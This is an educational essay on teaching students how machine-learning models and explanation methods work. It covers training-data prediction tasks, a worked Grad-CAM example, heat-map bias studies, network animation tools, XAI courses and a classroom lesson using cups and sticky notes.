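The same doubt applies to the students who blamed the training data. A physics student who answers every question with "because of gravity" will often be right, but her teacher will not conclude that she understands falling bodies. "The training data was bad" is even harder to prove wrong, because it can explain any mistake. Whether the model gets a capital city right or wrong, a student can attribute the answer to the quality of the data. A student who understands how training data affects a model should be able to predict which changes to the data will alter the output, and how.

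The Little Language Machine would be good for testing this, because a class can retrain the model in minutes. Suppose the students have trained a model on children's stories that contain no geography. The teacher describes a change, each student writes down a prediction, and the class then makes the change to check the predictions. The expected results below are only what the notional machine implies, so the teacher should run each case in advance.

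| Change | Expected result | A wrong prediction, and the picture behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Replace "Tom" with "Zog" in every story and train a new model | It writes about Zog | It still writes about Tom, because it knows ordinary names |
| Add 100 stories about volcanoes but do not train again | No change | It can now write about volcanoes, because it has more data |
| Train ten times as long on the same stories, then ask for the capital of Peru | Smoother text, but no reliable answer | "Lima", because the earlier training was too short |
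| Add "The capital of Peru is Quito" 500 times and "The capital of Peru is Lima" once, then train a new model | "Quito" | "Lima", because it checks the web or knows better |

The second and third changes matter most. A student who has learned only that models need more data and longer training will get both wrong. To get them right, a student has to know that data affects a model only through training, and that training on a text cannot teach the model facts that are not in it. A student who still believes that the model searches the web should get the fourth change wrong, however she answers an open question.

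The students should make these predictions before they see any results, and a randomly chosen half should make them before they have trained a model. Researchers could then compare the predictions with the explanations. If students who blame the training data predict no better than those who blame the prompt, the phrase is probably a stock answer. If they predict much better, particularly on the second and third changes, many of them have a mental model they can use.

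A further task could test whether that model extends to other systems. Each student could choose ten new training photographs to correct the classifier that labelled an empty glass "astronaut". A student who thinks that more data is always better might add ten more astronauts in helmets. A student who suspects that the classifier relies on the round visor would add astronauts without helmets, and round glass objects under other labels. These are the varied examples and counterexamples that Hitron and colleagues were looking for. The teacher could then retrain the classifier on each student's choice and test it on a goldfish bowl.

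## Explanations and visualisations as teaching material

A heat map is a saliency map that marks the important regions of a picture in colour. Researchers use heat maps to study a particular model. Teachers can also give them to pupils and have them ask how the map was made, what it leaves out and whether to believe it. Other teaching material animates the numbers that pass through a network, so that students can watch a computation that is normally hidden.

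### How Grad-CAM draws a heat map

Several classroom tools use Grad-CAM or CAM, the older method it extends. Hilke and colleagues chose CAM for their game. Both methods explain convolutional networks, image classifiers that apply the same small detectors all over a picture. Each detector produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that records how strongly the detector responded in each region. CAM needs a particular kind of final layer, while Grad-CAM works with any convolutional network.

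*HMC-net*, which applies Grad-CAM to breast X-rays, and *Explainability of deep learning models in medical video analysis* describe the same procedure:

1. Run the picture through the network and keep the feature maps from one late layer.
2. Choose a label. Work backwards from its score to find how much the score would change if each number in each feature map rose slightly. These rates of change are the gradients.
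3. Average the gradients over each feature map. The average is that map's weight for the chosen label.
4. Multiply each feature map by its weight and add up the results, region by region.
5. Replace negative totals with zero, because the map is meant to show only what counted in favour of the label.
6. Enlarge the grid to the size of the picture and colour it.

In symbols, heat map = max(0, α₁A₁ + α₂A₂ + …), where the A's are the feature maps and the α's are their weights.

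Suppose a classifier has labelled a photograph "nurse". To keep the arithmetic short, the picture has only four regions and the layer only two feature maps, with invented numbers:

| | Face and hair | Wall | Coat | Stethoscope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature map 1 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Gradients for map 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Feature map 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Gradients for map 2 | −0.4 | −0.6 | −0.7 | −0.3 |
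| Weighted total | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Heat map | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The gradients average 0.5 for the first feature map and −0.5 for the second, and these averages are the weights. The face and hair are brightest in the finished picture, and the coat is faint. The stethoscope is the same colour as the wall, although the stethoscope counted against "nurse" and the wall made no difference. A pupil who sees only this picture will conclude that the classifier ignored the stethoscope. A second map, drawn for the label "doctor", might correct that mistake.

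The smooth colours also hide how coarse the map is. If the grid has seven squares on each side and the picture is 224 pixels wide, each square covers 32 by 32 pixels, so the map can't separate a pair of glasses from the eyes behind them. These limits apply even though Grad-CAM passed the test with scrambled networks.

### A bias that has a place in the picture

*Grad-CAM* (2016), the paper that introduced the method, includes an example that suits a classroom well. The researchers trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, using the top 250 pictures for each word from an image search engine. The heat maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. When the researchers looked at the training pictures, they found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. Sorting these pictures by gender alone would get about 86% of them right, so the network could easily have learned the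 stereotype. The researchers then added female doctors and male nurses, keeping the number of pictures per label the same.

A single map that highlights a face is weak evidence of gender bias, since the classifier might be responding to a surgical mask or the lighting. *Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations* (2020) therefore counted how many maps highlighted the face, head, hair or headwear typical of one gender, which the researchers had decided in advance would indicate bias. They inspected 50 maps by hand for each group of people and each model. The more biased the model, the more of its maps met this criterion. Pupils could do such a count themselves, which would teach them not to judge a model by one striking picture. However, the count depends on someone knowing beforehand which regions would suggest bias.

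*Using explainability to help children understand Gender Bias in AI* (Melsión et al., 2021) presents a teaching platform with a classifier that explains its predictions using Grad-CAM maps. In a study of 78 pupils aged 10 to 14, the improvement in their understanding of gender bias was statistically significant, though not necessarily large. The pupils also became better at recognising biased predictions when they worked with the classifier that displayed its maps. These results are encouraging because earlier research had found bias a difficult topic for students.

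### A bias that has none

Adults did much worse in a controlled online study. For *Do explanations expose bias?*, Rodrigues, Ehinger and colleagues (2025) trained three face-recognition models on artificial faces. The fair model's training set was balanced. One biased model's training set showed light-skinned faces only from the front, and the other's showed dark-skinned faces only from the front. Forty participants each completed 32 trials in which they compared heat maps from two models. The maps came from Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer and divides it among the pixels.

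When the biased model's training images showed dark-skinned faces only from the front, participants chose the fair model 52.8% of the time, which is close to chance (p = 0.36). When the images showed light-skinned faces only from the front, participants chose the biased model 58.1% of the time (p = 0.005). Their confidence did not consistently follow which model was fair. The second result may be less certain than its p-value suggests, because the paper's binomial test treats every choice as independent, but each person made many choices and may have had a habit, such as preferring maps with one compact bright spot. Even so, nothing in these figures suggests that the maps helped.

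The two studies don't contradict each other. They differ in the participants, the method of drawing maps and the task, so we can't be certain which difference mattered. I think the most likely one is the kind of bias.

If a classifier relies on hair, a heat map will highlight the hair. The face-recognition models had a gap in their training, which a heat map cannot show because it only marks parts of the input image. A model trained without dark-skinned faces in profile may well use the eyes and nose of every face, as a fair model would, and still fail on those profiles. Comparing its error rates on profiles from each group would reveal the fault without a heat map.

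### Watching a network compute

Animations show students the steps between a model's input and output. *AnimatedLLM* (Kasner and Dušek, 2026) presents a web page that shows people without technical training how a language model works. A learner picks a prompt and one of four views. The simple view of text generation shows the model splitting the prompt into tokens and adding new ones, and the probabilities of the candidates. The detailed view follows the embeddings through the layers until they become those probabilities. The other two views show training by comparing the model's prediction with the actual next token. The learner can pause at any point or move forward one step at a time. The page is available in five languages, so a class can also compare how a model splits an English sentence and a Czech one.

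The page plays back recordings that Kasner and Dušek made by running five open models on chosen prompts. This lets it run in any browser, but it also means a learner can't test an idea by typing in her own prompt. A teacher who can program may record new prompts with scripts that Kasner and Dušek provide. The learner can still stop before each new token, write down which candidate she expects to be the most probable, and then step forward.

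*NeuroViz* (Sharma and Rawassizadeh, 2026) shows a small network while it trains. A learner might choose a well-known set of flower measurements and train the network to distinguish three species of iris. She adds layers and neurons, sets how fast the network learns and presses "Play". Green pulses run from the inputs to the outputs, and each neuron displays its activation. Red pulses then carry the error back, and the weights change as the pulses arrive. If she points at a neuron, she sees the sum it is calculating. She can also enter her own flower measurements and get a prediction.

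The moving pulses simplify training by showing the weights change one after another. In ordinary training, the program calculates all the changes using the old weights, then applies them together. Without a brief explanation from a teacher, a student may conclude that the error reaches the early layers through weights that have already been corrected.

### Liking a tool and learning from it

Sharma and Rawassizadeh asked 31 graduate students to try *NeuroViz* and six other tools for five to seven minutes each and then fill in a questionnaire. *NeuroViz* scored 80.97 out of 100 on the System Usability Scale, a standard set of ten statements about how usable a system is. TensorFlow Playground, an older tool for experimenting with small networks, scored 77.82, and the difference was not statistically significant.

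These scores don't measure learning. All the participants had already studied neural networks, and nobody tested what they knew before or after. Of the 26 who gave a clear answer, 19 said the tools had changed how transparent they found neural networks, but they had just used seven tools, so the change can't be attributed to *NeuroViz* alone. One participant said a newcomer wouldn't necessarily understand what was going on. Sharma and Rawassizadeh leave learning outcomes to a later study.

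A short test of learning could ask students which way each of a neuron's weights will move, and which will move more. Suppose the neuron receives the inputs 2 and 1, with weights of 0.5 and −1 and a constant of 1. Its total is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, and the total should be higher to reduce the error. Both weights will rise, because both inputs are positive, and the first will rise twice as much, because its input is twice as large. A student who watched the animation without understanding it may answer that red pulses make weights smaller. If students answer such questions better after using the tool than after spending the same time with a textbook, the tool teaches something.

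The evidence for *AnimatedLLM* is more informal. Kasner and Dušek showed early versions to high-school students at a university open day and another outreach event. The feedback was generally positive, and the animations gave the presenters something concrete to discuss with the students. This is a good reason to try the page in class, but it doesn't show what the students learned.

Surveys of attitudes have the same limitation. In *A Computing Education Perspective on AI Explainability*, Issa and Romeike regard an explanation as something a teacher designs for particular users. They made materials for a program that comments on students' reflective writing: short lessons on its techniques, a diagram of its parts, an overview of what happens to the students' data, and cards about its limits and ethics. After students had used the program and these materials, the share willing to use such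 a program to reflect on their classroom experience rose from 45.5% to 66.7%, and the share worried about privacy rose from 60% to 75%.

Issa and Romeike offer the survey, which had 18 respondents, only as an illustration. One of the percentages from before the course is 64.1%, which is impossible with 18 or fewer respondents. More people seem to have answered the first survey than the second, so some of the change may be due to who dropped out. None of the reported questions asked students to predict what the program would do with a piece of writing.

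### Teaching the limits of explanations

Students who will use explanation methods at work need to know when the methods mislead. *Explainability in machine learning* (Bueff et al., 2025) describes a course for master's students at the University of Edinburgh, with nine lectures and four practical workbooks. The course begins with the difference between transparent and opaque models, then covers several methods, including SHAP, counterfactuals and a method that extracts if-then rules from a collection of decision trees.

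Each lecture ends with open questions. Would a combination of transparent models be transparent? Would you prefer a medical system that is 98% accurate or a transparent one that is 88% accurate? How could a biased model be built so that SHAP doesn't reveal its bias? The last lecture covers the limits of explanation methods. Many rely on approximations that can make an explanation wrong, and they can't distinguish causes from correlations. Researchers also don't agree on what a good explanation is.

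For the final project, students choose a data set, train a model and use at least two explanation methods to persuade an imaginary client, such as a bank, to accept or reject the model. The exercise makes students connect an explanation to a decision. It may also teach them to pick whichever explanation supports their side, so a teacher might ask each student to also argue the opposite case.

Sixteen students rated the course favourably in a survey, giving it an overall score of 12,050. Bueff and colleagues calculated this score by converting each answer to a value between −100 and 100 and adding up the answers to 12 questions. If all the students answered every question, the maximum score was 19,200 and the average answer was about 4.3 on a scale of 1 to 5.

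The projects are more informative. Every student passed, and about 89% used three or more methods. Most of these students compared SHAP and LIME importance scores. Bueff and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that students were checking their results, but agreement between the two methods is weak evidence that the scores are right, since a classifier built to make one method give misleading scores can do the same to the other. About 15% of students barely passed because they made little use of what they had learned from the explanations.

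According to Bueff and colleagues, most students found it hardest to interpret and evaluate the output. The students' own ratings barely show this, since they rated their ability to evaluate explanations at about 3.9 out of 5, almost the same as their ability to design the procedure. Bueff and colleagues suggest giving future students deliberately faulty explanations and asking them to find the problem. This would be a much better check than a rating, because confidence alone wouldn't be enough to pass it.

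*Designing Learning Experiences to Teach About Human-Centered XAI* describes a short exercise from guest lectures at Carnegie Mellon University that introduces the limits of heat maps. Each student gets a photograph of a Doberman and uses the colours of a heat map to paint over the regions she considers most important for recognising the breed. A web page displays her painting next to the model's map. After five minutes, the students share their paintings and discuss what surprised them. Their paintings usually differ from one another as well as from the model's map. The lecturer can add that the same method gives different maps for different networks.

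However, a mismatch may arise because the model relies on something odd, the map is wrong, or the student simply recognises dogs in her own way. The teacher asks her what matters for recognising a Doberman, so her painting doesn't show what she expected the model to do. If the teacher instead asks her to predict the model's map, she learns something about her own mental model from a mismatch.

In *Box 19*, school material from the German university FAU, students test how explanations change their confidence in an AI system's results. Recording their accuracy too would be useful. When volunteers in Hong and Roth's study read a language model's explanations, their confidence rose far more than their predictions improved. A class that found the same gap in its own results would probably remember it.

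### A lesson with cups and spoons

A teacher can combine these ideas in a lesson that needs only a browser tool for training a classifier, a way to display heat maps, some crockery and a pad of yellow sticky notes. Photographing objects also avoids collecting pictures of children's faces.

**Train.** The pupils take 20 photographs of different cups, each with a yellow note near it, and 20 photographs of spoons without a note. Before training, the teacher asks everyone to list all the differences between the two piles. Pupils who write only "cups and spoons" have not yet thought about the data as the classifier receives it. The pupils then train the classifier and try it on a few new photographs made the same way. It will probably get them all right. This step teaches that a good score on familiar pictures doesn't show what a classifier relies on.

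**Predict.** The teacher shows a new photograph of a cup and a note, overlaid with a seven-by-seven grid. Each pupil marks the five squares she expects to be brightest on the heat map for "cup" and writes down why. The predictions need to be in writing because nearly everyone will later remember having suspected the note. The marks also show the teacher how each pupil pictures the classifier. For example, a pupil who marks the cup probably expects the program to know what a cup is.

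**Compare.** The class now looks at the map. Five squares chosen at random would produce about half a match with the five brightest on average (5 × 5 ÷ 49 ≈ 0.5), so three or four matches are much better than luck. If the note is bright, pupils will want to say that the classifier "looks for the yellow note". The teacher can then explain that a heat map shows where the evidence lies, not what the classifier found there. To check that pupils understand, the teacher can ask each of them for two explanations that fit the map equally well. For instance, the classifier might respond to the colour yellow, or to anything flat and square.

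**Alter.** The pupils then change the scene. They photograph a cup and a spoon, each with and without the note, after writing down what every explanation predicts. These are invented results for the classifier's confidence that the picture shows a cup:

| | With the note | Without the note |
|---|---|---|
| Cup | 97% | 58% |
| Spoon | 71% | 4% |

The note adds 39 percentage points for the cup and 67 for the spoon, an average of 53. Replacing the spoon with a cup adds 26 points with the note and 54 without it, an average of 40. So this classifier uses both, and the note has the larger average effect. Testing a green note would distinguish between the two explanations from the previous step, because it is square but not yellow. If the map had highlighted only the cup, these results would show that the map was misleading, and pupils should trust the experiment over the map. The teacher can check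 what pupils have learned by asking which of the four photographs could be left out. The answer is the cup with the note and the spoon without it, because they resemble the training pictures and so can't distinguish a classifier that uses the note from one that uses the cup.

The classifier may call the spoon without a note a spoon partly because the note is missing, but the heat map can't highlight something that isn't in the image. Pupils who see this are ready to learn about the kind of bias that the adults in the face-recognition study failed to spot.

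As a final check, the teacher brings a second classifier without saying what is wrong with it. Its training pictures show every cup from above and the spoons from all angles, with no notes anywhere. The heat maps may look sensible, with the cup bright and the table dark. Each pupil gets the training pictures and may take three new photographs to find the fault. Pupils who have learned only to look for a strange bright spot will conclude that the classifier works, while those who have learned to check which cases the training data leaves out will photograph a cup from the side.

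A teacher with two similar classes could also test whether the heat maps help. One class would do the whole lesson, and the other would spend the heat map time on more altered photographs. Both would then get the second classifier, and the teacher would count how many pupils in each class found the fault.
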